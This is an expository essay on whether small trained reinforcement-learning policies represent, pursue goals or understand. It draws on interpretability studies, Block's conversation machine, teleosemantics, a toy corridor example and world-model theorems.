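# Do small trained policies understand anything? The evidence from behaviour and internal structure

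## Small trained policies and the question of understanding

In machine learning, a policy is a function from what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a robot, a simulated insect or a video game character. The definition doesn't restrict how the function works. The textbook chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search*, for example, counts as policies both lookup tables and neural networks, whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters.

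Some neural-network policies are small enough that researchers can test them in thousands of chosen situations and trace a good part of the computation behind each action. This makes them useful for studying the old question of whether a trained system that reliably does the right thing represents its surroundings, plans, pursues a goal or understands anything, and what evidence would show that it does.

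The networks that researchers have examined in this way vary widely in size. The smallest are evolved agents with about a dozen artificial neurons. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analysed one with fourteen (seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons) that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues analysed a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network with 1.29 million parameters to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

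The fourth case, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, is not small, with 109 million parameters. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied it without the search program that normally runs with it. It belongs with the others because it keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it computes about a given square much as they can with a position in a maze.

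### How reward shapes a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, the environment returns a number (the reward) after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

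The Sokoban player's training reward specified little about how to solve a level. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing the level. A four-box level solved in 50 steps earns 9 points before discounting if no box leaves its target, and the same level solved in 100 steps earns 4. The reward has no term for planning ahead or recognising a hopeless position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the same point about language models. We learn little about how a network predicts the next word from knowing that training rewarded it for doing so.

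The Sokoban training was also model-free, meaning the network was not given a simulator of the game in which to try out moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, contrast such networks with MuZero, which runs a search algorithm over an explicit model of its environment. MuZero's designers built planning into the system, whereas any planning in a model-free network must have come from training.

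Beer instead used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the agent. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes this method as starting with a varied set of policies, running each one in the environment and improving the set over many rounds. Beer's version also scored each candidate only on the outcome, measured over 24 falling objects by how close the agent ended up to the circles and how far from the diamonds.

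### Activations, channels and recurrence

Training sets a network's parameters, most of which are weights, the strengths of the connections between units. Activations, by contrast, are the values the units take on while the network processes an input, and they change with the input. In a convolutional network, a design common for images and board games, the activations are arranged in grids called channels. Each channel holds the value of one quantity at every position in the image. For example, a channel might have high values wherever there is a wall and low values elsewhere.

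The maze solver has 15 convolutional layers. Mini and colleagues concentrated on a point about halfway through the network, where it has 128 channels of 16 × 16 positions each, or 32,768 activations for each observation of a maze. These activations are easy to inspect because a researcher can print any channel as a small picture and compare it with the maze.

A network without recurrence computes each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network carries some of its activations over to the next step, so it can build on earlier computation. The Sokoban player of Bush and colleagues has three recurrent layers that each run three times per move, for a total of nine layer updates. Each layer has 32 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, the same size as the board. If the network forms a plan and improves it over several moves, the natural place to look for that plan is in the activations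 it carries forward.

### Behavioural and structural evidence

Evidence about a policy is either behavioural or structural. Behavioural evidence is what the policy does in situations a researcher has chosen. Structural evidence comes from the activations and weights that produce the behaviour.

Trained systems are usually checked by testing their behaviour. The best-known weakness of this method appears under distribution shift, when the situations in testing differ from those in training. During the maze solver's training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block at the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. Tests on mazes like those used in training could hardly have exposed this, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner are nearly the same in them.

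Testing more widely helps, but according to a well-known philosophical argument, even unlimited testing would leave the question of understanding partly open. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether the partner is a person or a machine. The number of sequences of sentences that someone could type in an hour is huge but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them, picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party responds sensibly, and records these on tape.

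When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits any wit in its replies to the programmers who thought of them. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

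One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since Block himself puts the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. A defender of behavioural tests could instead define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the added condition concerns what happens inside the machine.

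For real networks the condition does a lot of work. Put four targets, four boxes and a player on an empty 8 × 8 Sokoban board and there are about 24 trillion arrangements, before anyone adds a wall. Storing one of four moves for each would take some 48 trillion bits. A network with 1.29 million parameters, at 32 bits each, holds about 41 million. So the Sokoban player cannot be a complete table of unrelated answers, and simple counting is enough to show it. (The count is itself a structural fact, if a crude one.)

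The counting argument does not rule out more modest mechanisms. Block noted that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need only a fairly small store of conversations and a bag of tricks, and something like this is the plausible alternative for trained networks. Jenner and colleagues ask whether the chess network looks ahead or relies on a large collection of simple heuristics and memorised data. The Sokoban player performs better when given extra time to compute, as one would expect of a planner, but Bush and colleagues declined to infer planning from this because some other mechanism might produce the same behaviour in the environments studied.

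### A coin in a corridor

A toy example can show exactly how much each kind of evidence establishes. A corridor has ten squares, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, and contains an agent and a coin. At every step, the policy receives a picture of the corridor and moves the agent one square left or right. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. During training, the coin is always on square 10, and the agent starts anywhere from square 1 to square 9.

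Consider three policies:

- Policy A steps right, whatever the picture shows.
- Policy B works out the coin's position c and the agent's position p, then steps right if c is greater than p and left if c is smaller.
- Policy C contains a stored picture of every possible layout with the correct move filed under it. It finds the stored picture that matches the corridor and makes that move.

With ten squares for the coin and nine remaining for the agent, there are 90 layouts.

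| Where the coin is | Layouts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On square 10, as in training | 9 | right | right | right |
| Right of the agent, but not on square 10 | 36 | right | right | right |
| Left of the agent | 45 | right | left | left |

All three policies make the same moves and collect the same reward in the nine training layouts, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. Any policy that steps right in those nine layouts scores perfectly, whatever it does in the other 81. With two possible moves in each of the 81, there are 2⁸¹ such policies, or roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴. Which one emerges depends on things other than the reward, such as the network's architecture, its starting weights and the biases of the training algorithm. Policy C is rather artificial, because training with the coin on square 10 would never supply the correct answers for the other 81 layouts. Somebody has to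 write them in, as Block's programmers did.

When the coin is moved to square 3 and the agent starts on square 6, policy A walks away from the coin while B and C walk towards it. This one trial is enough to tell A from the other two, but only because the agent starts to the right of the coin. If the agent always started on square 1, policy A would bump into every coin on its way right and get a perfect score on the shifted test as well.

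The same difficulty comes up in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, much as policy A would. An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers calculated how often that would happen and used it as a baseline.

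Policies B and C are harder to tell apart because they make the same move in all 90 layouts. They are identical as functions, so no arrangement of this corridor can distinguish them. A corridor of twelve squares would be too long for a table with 90 entries, but a table with 132 entries would handle it, and a large enough table could be built for any length the tester chooses. Block gives much the same reply to critics who complain that his machine can only pass tests of limited length.

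Looking inside the policies does distinguish them. Suppose policy B is a network in which one activation equals the coin's position and another equals the agent's. The coin is on square 8, and a researcher overwrites the coin activation with the value 2. The policy should now step left from squares 3 to 7, where it used to step right, and should move as before from squares 1, 9 and 10. The researcher can predict all of this before making the edit. Policy C has no such number to overwrite, because it matches whole pictures and no part of it stands for the coin alone. Changing one of its stored moves alters its behaviour in only one of the 90 layouts.

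The contrast is a bit cleaner here than in a real network. If the table has a row for each agent position and a column for each coin position, editing the column number has the same effect as editing B's activation. A successful edit therefore shows that something carries the coin's position through to the action, but shows less about how the rest of the computation uses it. Real activations are also unlabelled, so researchers first have to find the ones that carry the coin's position. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that being able to read a fact off a network's activations does not show that the network uses it.

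Suppose the edits work, and policy B contains a number that tracks the coin and steers the agent. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things connect rather than accumulating facts. By that standard, B comes slightly closer to understanding than C, because it handles all 90 layouts with one comparison, while C needs 90 separate entries. But B is still only comparing two numbers, and many people would hesitate to call that understanding. Block argued that one kind of mechanism is too poor to count as intelligent, but he admitted that he could not say much about what a richer one needs, so his argument is of limited help here. Which further facts about B's behaviour or internal workings would justify saying that it understands where the coin is?

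## Criteria for attributing representation, goals and understanding

Philosophers' criteria for when a system has beliefs, goals or understanding differ mainly in what they count as evidence. Some require only behaviour, some require a history of selection or training, and some require a particular kind of mechanism. The three corridor policies are convenient test cases for these criteria. Policy A always steps right, B compares the coin's position with the agent's, and C looks up the whole picture in a table.

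### Predicting behaviour from goals

Daniel Dennett's proposal is the most permissive. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. In the third approach, which Dennett called the intentional stance, we assume the thing has the beliefs and goals that suit its situation and work out what it ought to do next. People playing against a chess program take this stance without thinking, because working through the code would take far too long. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and nobody needs to find a special inner state that makes it so.

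MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of goal-directedness. A system's decisions are goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict them by supposing that the system is trying to achieve it. The score is lowest for random behaviour and highest for a system that always takes the best action. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe this measure and then argue against it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

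The corridor gives exact numbers for a simplified version of this. The two candidate goals are reaching the coin and getting as far right as possible. The coin goal predicts all 90 of B's moves and all 90 of C's, but only 45 of A's, which is no better than guessing. The rightward goal predicts all 90 of A's moves, but only 45 of B's and 45 of C's. In the nine training layouts, both goals predict every move of all three policies. The method can therefore distinguish A from the other two once the coin moves, but it can never distinguish B from C, because it uses only their moves. Anyone who accepts Block's argument about the conversation machine will think the method leaves out something important.

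Rajcic and Søgaard argue instead that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Several of their examples are variations on a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as possible at getting some. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial defence, a proof that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. But whether the mouse "affects" its meeting with the black hole depends on how the modeller describes the situation.

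The more serious difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger, and all of these goals predict the same moves in the maze. In general, it is hard to tell a system pursuing a state in which propositions p₁ to pₙ are true from one pursuing a state in which pₙ₊₁ is also true.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a network's internal structure would settle the matter. Different networks may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may still be looking for cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier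 did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the networks only sorted points into two groups and the classifier was given only raw weights, not activations. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault.

The argument about descriptions is better, but it proves less than Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests. Once someone has fixed the candidate goals and the test situations, each goal's score for predicting the moves, whether 90 out of 90 or 45 out of 90, is the same for every observer. The observer chooses the candidates, and anyone who suspects another goal can build a situation in which it predicts something different. Testing can't exclude every finer description, but this is equally true of mice and people. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep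 to suitable settings.

### What a state was selected or trained to track

An account of representation has to explain how beliefs can be false. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a problem that Jerry Fodor raised and called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and we conclude that it represents dogs. Then, in poor light, a horse produces the same state. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and the person has made no mistake.

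Teleosemantic theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea, explain representation in terms of function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts, so pumping is their function. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking. A representation can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

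Their standard example is a frog catching flies. Cells in the frog's visual system respond to small dark things moving across its view and trigger a flick of the tongue. The frog will also snap at a small pellet tossed past it, and philosophers disagree about whether it has misrepresented the pellet. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. The tongue-flick helped frogs survive when there was food to catch, so on her account the signal represents food and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Neander looks at the cells that produce the signal, which evolution selected for responding to something small, dark and moving. She concludes that the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though it isn't food. Fodor thought the dispute showed a flaw in the whole approach, because small dark moving things were mostly food in the ponds where frogs evolved, so selection would have favoured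 the same frogs under either description.

The CoinRun agents raise the same problem, with the training environment in place of the pond. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could earn the reward by tracking either one. If the coin is then moved and the agent runs past it, whether this is an error depends on whether the agent's states had the function of tracking the coin or the end of the level. The agent's training history does not settle this.

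Suppose policy B was trained with the coin always on square 10. Its coin activation was 10 throughout training, and nothing in its history makes it the activation's function to track the coin rather than the end of the corridor. If training with scattered coins had produced the same network, there would be a good case that it represents the coins. Two networks with identical weights could then represent different things, and no experiment on the networks themselves would reveal the difference.

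Donald Davidson's Swampman is a more extreme version of this. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate behaves exactly as the person would, but it has no evolutionary history, so on the classical versions of teleosemantics its internal states represent nothing. Many people find this very hard to believe. Shea, as Landau and Keren report, accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled representations but holds that it would acquire them by interacting with its surroundings, learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can therefore come from learning or design as well as from evolution. This reply applies better to trained networks than to networks that get their weights by chance. If someone drew random weights, happened to get policy B and then froze them, the network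 could never acquire functions by learning.

Beckmann and Queloz, following Mollo and Millière, count training as a form of selection. A state gets its function from a process that preserves it because of its effects, and training does this. Beer's agent fits this account almost literally, since it was produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no breeding population, but it also strengthens whatever led to reward, which seems close enough. However, the training environment limits which functions training can give a state, because training cannot select between two things that always occurred together.

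In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) raises the deeper objection that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain representation with concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Fred Dretske, for example, tried to show how a state that merely indicates something becomes a representation during learning. Wu replies that the system must already have the right architecture for using the state. But Wu is asking how representation first arises, and distinguishes this from the question of what an existing representation is about. The second question is more pressing for a maze-solving network, because researchers want to know whether a state is about the cheese or the corner.

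### Operational tests for networks

A network's history is hard to experiment on, so several philosophers have proposed criteria that researchers can check on the finished network. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes three from Harding. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property for some input.

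Yetman prefers four conditions. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if:

- R carries information about z;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives minor changes in the surrounding conditions;
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman offers these four criteria as jointly sufficient for representation but takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

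The information condition is defined by mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where the entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If all 90 corridor layouts are equally likely, the coin may be on any of ten squares, and the uncertainty about its position is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Knowing B's coin activation removes all of it. The agent and the coin never share a square, so knowing the agent's position leaves nine possible squares for the coin, and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The activation for the agent's own position therefore also carries 0.15 bits about the coin, though nobody would say that it represents the coin.

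A policy can receive information without using it. The picture that policy A receives contains the full 3.32 bits about the coin's position, but A does not use them. A measurement can also find no information for a trivial reason. The coin never moves in the nine training layouts, so its position is never uncertain, and a researcher who examined B only in those layouts would find no information about it.

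*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal encoding of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing cannot add information about the input, but it can change the format. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, therefore ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only further processing puts it in a form that a simple decoder can read, and even then the brain might not use it.

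Information alone doesn't explain error either. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so by that measure the states are not in error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out a related difficulty in Dretske's notion of information. For Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which makes false information impossible by definition.

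Some representations work like maps, in that relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such correspondences are easy to find, because some mapping exists between almost any two structures. A correspondence amounts to representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. Otherwise it may be a coincidence, or the states may correspond to something else that resembles the thing in question. In the maze solver's training mazes, for instance, a channel tracking the top-right corner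 would have looked much like a channel tracking the cheese. In any convolutional policy, neighbouring activations stand for neighbouring squares because the designers arranged them that way, so a map-like grid there is to be expected.

Harding and Yetman disagree about whether the possibility of misrepresentation should be a criterion for representation. Yetman leaves it out because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who holds the compass the wrong way round will get lost even with a perfect map of Toronto, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do very well by sticking to them. These examples show that success is a poor measure of accuracy. But in both of them there is still a fact about whether the map matches the streets, so they don't show that the possibility of error is dispensable. Wu counts the possibility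 of error among the core marks of the kind of representation that theories of cognition set out to explain.

Errors are also the best way to find out experimentally what a state is about. If a smudge on the picture makes B misread the coin's position, B does exactly what would be right if the coin were at the misread position, just as it does when its coin activation is overwritten. An experimenter can therefore infer the specific content of the mistake from B's behaviour.

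Policy C meets these criteria better than one might expect. When the current picture matches entry 57, for example, the number 57 fixes the positions of both coin and agent, so it carries the full 3.32 bits about the coin. It also determines the move. C arguably represents the layout as a whole, though no part of C represents the coin separately. C is not robust, because a single stray pixel leaves it with no matching picture. A more tolerant table could group similar pictures, but Yetman argues that the groups would be representations of features. The line between looking things up and representing them is therefore less sharp than Block's machine makes it seem.

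One may still object that the criteria are too easy to satisfy. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, switches the heating and keeps the room warm in all sorts of weather, so it seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. Yetman does want to keep the notion from spreading to everything. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink for a driver whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink. That excludes idle correlations but not thermostats. The better response is to accept the thermostat and expect little to follow from it, since Yetman claims only that representation is a foundation for concepts, beliefs or understanding and stays neutral on whether language models have any of those. (Some researchers go the other way and explain the behaviour of small evolved agents without representations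 of any kind.)

### Three tiers of understanding

Understanding should require more than a single working representation. Beckmann and Queloz treat it as a grasp of connections, divide it into three tiers, and describe the mechanism each tier requires.

Conceptual understanding requires a feature, meaning an internal state that connects the many appearances of one thing. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. The feature reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

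State-of-the-world understanding needs links between features. For lasting facts, such as which city a bridge is in, the weights can store the links. Facts that change require activations that the network keeps up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello without seeing a board. Researchers could use linear classifiers to read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip or remove a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board.

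Principled understanding needs a circuit, a part of the network that computes answers by a general rule, which makes storing separate cases unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112, so 55 + 71 makes 13. The network first memorised its training examples from the 12,769 possible sums and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

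The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns a into the angle 2πka/113 for each of five whole numbers k, and uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to find the angle for a + b. It then scores every possible answer c using terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which are largest when c is correct. If the correct answer were 13, then with k = 1 alone, 12 and 14 would score 99.8 per cent as high. Adding the terms for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out.

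A sceptic can object that researchers may be reading order into a system that has none of its own. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, yet nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that simple linear classifiers were enough to find Othello-GPT's internal board, and that editing that board changed the network's moves in the expected way. The editing result is the stronger evidence, for the reasons Yetman and Williams give.

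Another objection comes from Beckmann and Queloz's own survey. Language models run many mechanisms in parallel, some general and some crude shortcuts, and the shortcuts can outweigh the general ones. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one should ask which mechanisms handle a given task, not whether the model as a whole understands.

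Their framework is about language models, and it applies unevenly to policies. A convolutional policy applies the same weights at every position, so it can recognise cheese anywhere in the maze with little extra learning. This is a modest achievement compared with connecting a photograph to a phrase in another language. For the second tier, Othello-GPT had to reconstruct a board it was never shown, whereas the maze solver receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, so we should expect to be able to decode the walls from its activations. Evidence from a policy is more informative when it concerns facts that the current picture doesn't show, such as an object that has gone out of view or the route the agent is about to take. The third tier applies with little change, because a rule can replace stored cases in a policy just as it can in arithmetic.

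In the corridor, policy B has an elementary version of each tier. One number represents the coin wherever it is, a comparison relates it to the agent, and the same comparison determines the move in every layout. But B has nothing it could use to work out what a step would do or why reaching the coin matters. Beckmann and Queloz think that the addition circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, partly because it unifies so many facts. B's comparison unifies 90 facts, so if unification is what counts, understanding comes in degrees and B has a very small amount. Anyone who finds that absurd will want to add another condition, most plausibly some grasp of the effects of actions.

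### Minimal agency and conscious experience

A system might represent its surroundings without being an agent. An image classifier, for example, may represent cats, but its answers don't change which picture comes next. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because their outputs affect what they encounter later and feedback has shaped those outputs towards a goal. He attributes acting for reasons, a richer status, only to systems that search ahead with a model of their environment.

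By these standards, policies A and B both qualify as products of minimal agency if reward shaped them, even though A is useless once the coin moves. Policy C doesn't, because somebody wrote its answers by hand. B and C make identical moves, but they differ here because the account is about why a system acts as it does. A frozen policy raises a further problem, since it no longer learns. One reply is that its actions still have the form they do because of past consequences, much as a habit does. Another is that the agent was the whole learning system and the frozen policy is only its product. Experiments on the finished network are unlikely to decide between these replies.

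An agent's goal is harder to identify when the agent isn't very good at its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model with about 20 billion parameters walk through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and the walls denser, so failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal. When the researchers left a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the agent also wanted the key or misjudged what it was for.

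Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions it encoded for the agent and the goal, and the model's actions broadly agreed with this map. The map allows a fairer test of the agent's goal, because an agent that walks directly to the wrong square may have the right goal but a wrong belief about where it is.

We cannot use these criteria to determine whether a system has conscious experience. Yetman's standard examples of representation, such as a cognitive map or a feature detector, are unconscious, and a system can track a coin, pursue it and apply a general rule without experiencing anything. An argument that a policy feels something would need a theory of what makes states conscious, and existing theories disagree about whether consciousness depends on the wide availability of information, a system's monitoring of its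 own states, a living body or something else.

### Five tests

The proposals overlap enough to yield a short list of tests that researchers can apply to real networks:

- Information: an internal state varies with some feature of the situation, in a set of cases where that feature does not simply go along with something else.
- Use: changing the state changes behaviour in the way that its supposed content predicts.
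- Possible error: the state can occur when the feature is absent or different, and behaviour then follows the state and not the facts.
- Generality: the behaviour, and the state behind it, hold up in situations that training did not include.
- Unification: one mechanism handles many cases that a table would have to store separately.

The first three criteria come from Harding, though Yetman has doubts about error. Generality is close to Yetman's robustness. The intentional stance is also most useful here, because candidate goals predict different behaviour only in some situations. Unification comes from Beckmann and Queloz. Researchers need to know a policy's training history to tell which situations are new to it, but that history is not a separate test.

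| Test | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the coin | Only in the picture it receives | In one activation | In the number of the matching entry |
| Use | None | Changing the activation redirects the agent | Changing the entry number gives the move for another layout |
| Possible error | Nothing that could be wrong | Can be wrong about the coin alone | Can be wrong about the whole layout |
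| Generality | Fails when the coin is to the left | All 90 layouts, and longer corridors if it can still read the positions | All 90 layouts and no others |
| Unification | One rule, which ignores the coin | One comparison | 90 separate entries |

Unification is not a sufficient criterion on its own. Policy A's rule, for example, is simpler than Policy B's and covers every layout, but it gives the wrong move in half of them.

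Generality is mainly tested through behaviour, while the other four criteria require examining the policy's internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the search for mechanisms still depends on careful behavioural studies, especially of unexpected behaviour and patterns of failure, because these show what a mechanism has to explain. The paper also distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the activations that carry it, from its content, what those activations represent. Researchers can locate a vehicle exactly and still be wrong about its content. For example, if they found the maze solver's "cheese" channel using only mazes with the cheese in the corner, they could not tell whether it represented the cheese or the corner.

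The tests apply to particular states and mechanisms, so the same network can pass a test for walls but fail it for cheese. They don't cover planning, for example, which needs separate conditions because a policy could represent its whole surroundings accurately and still choose each move without evaluating the next one.

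## What theorems say a competent agent must contain

A policy that evaluates its possible moves needs to predict their results. In reinforcement learning, a world model does this by giving the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a world model, because an agent can keep looking at the world instead of simulating it. Several theorists have tried to prove that agents that perform well enough must have one. Such a proof would let researchers infer a world model from good performance without examining the network's internals.

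### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results, from Conant and Ashby (1970), is usually quoted as the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." They considered a regulator whose responses, combined with events in the rest of the system, determine an outcome. They called the regulator optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, meaning that the outcomes vary as little as they can.

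Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting it towards the response with the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and drop the others. It then has exactly one response to each event, so its responses are a function of the events. Conant and Ashby count this function as a model.

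This is much weaker than the slogan. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. The function can also be constant, giving the same response to every event, as Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Policy A, which always steps right, is an example. While the coin is on square 10, every step brings the agent closer, so the outcome never varies and A is an optimal regulator. Its "model" of the corridor maps every layout to the same action. The outcomes don't have to be good either, since a heater that kept a room at exactly 45 °C would also produce outcomes with zero entropy.

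Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They look for a set of combined agent and environment states that all count as success and that the pair never leaves once inside. Given such a set, an observer can interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently with what the agent does and senses.

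Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the observer supplies it and it may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it holds doors open, but it has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues place many agents from artificial life research, including Beer's, between the two. Their theorem is sound, but like the intentional stance, it does not establish what happens inside the agent.

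### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by making the stronger assumption that the agent can pursue many different goals on request. Its environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. From state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far, and always gives the same action for the same inputs.

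A simple goal is a condition on the state and action that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has depth n, so "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3. A compound goal is met by completing any one of several sequences, and its depth is that of the longest one.

Richens and colleagues measure the agent's failure rate δ against the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, they require that

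P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

If even the best agent achieves a goal only 10 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to achieve it at least 8 per cent of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent, with n greater than 1, can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

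For P = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, the maximum error is 0.12 at depth 41 and 0.017 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that usually fails reveals accurate probabilities if the bound on its failure rate holds for deep enough goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.001 and the same δ, the maximum error at depth 2,001 is about 0.0011, which is larger than P.

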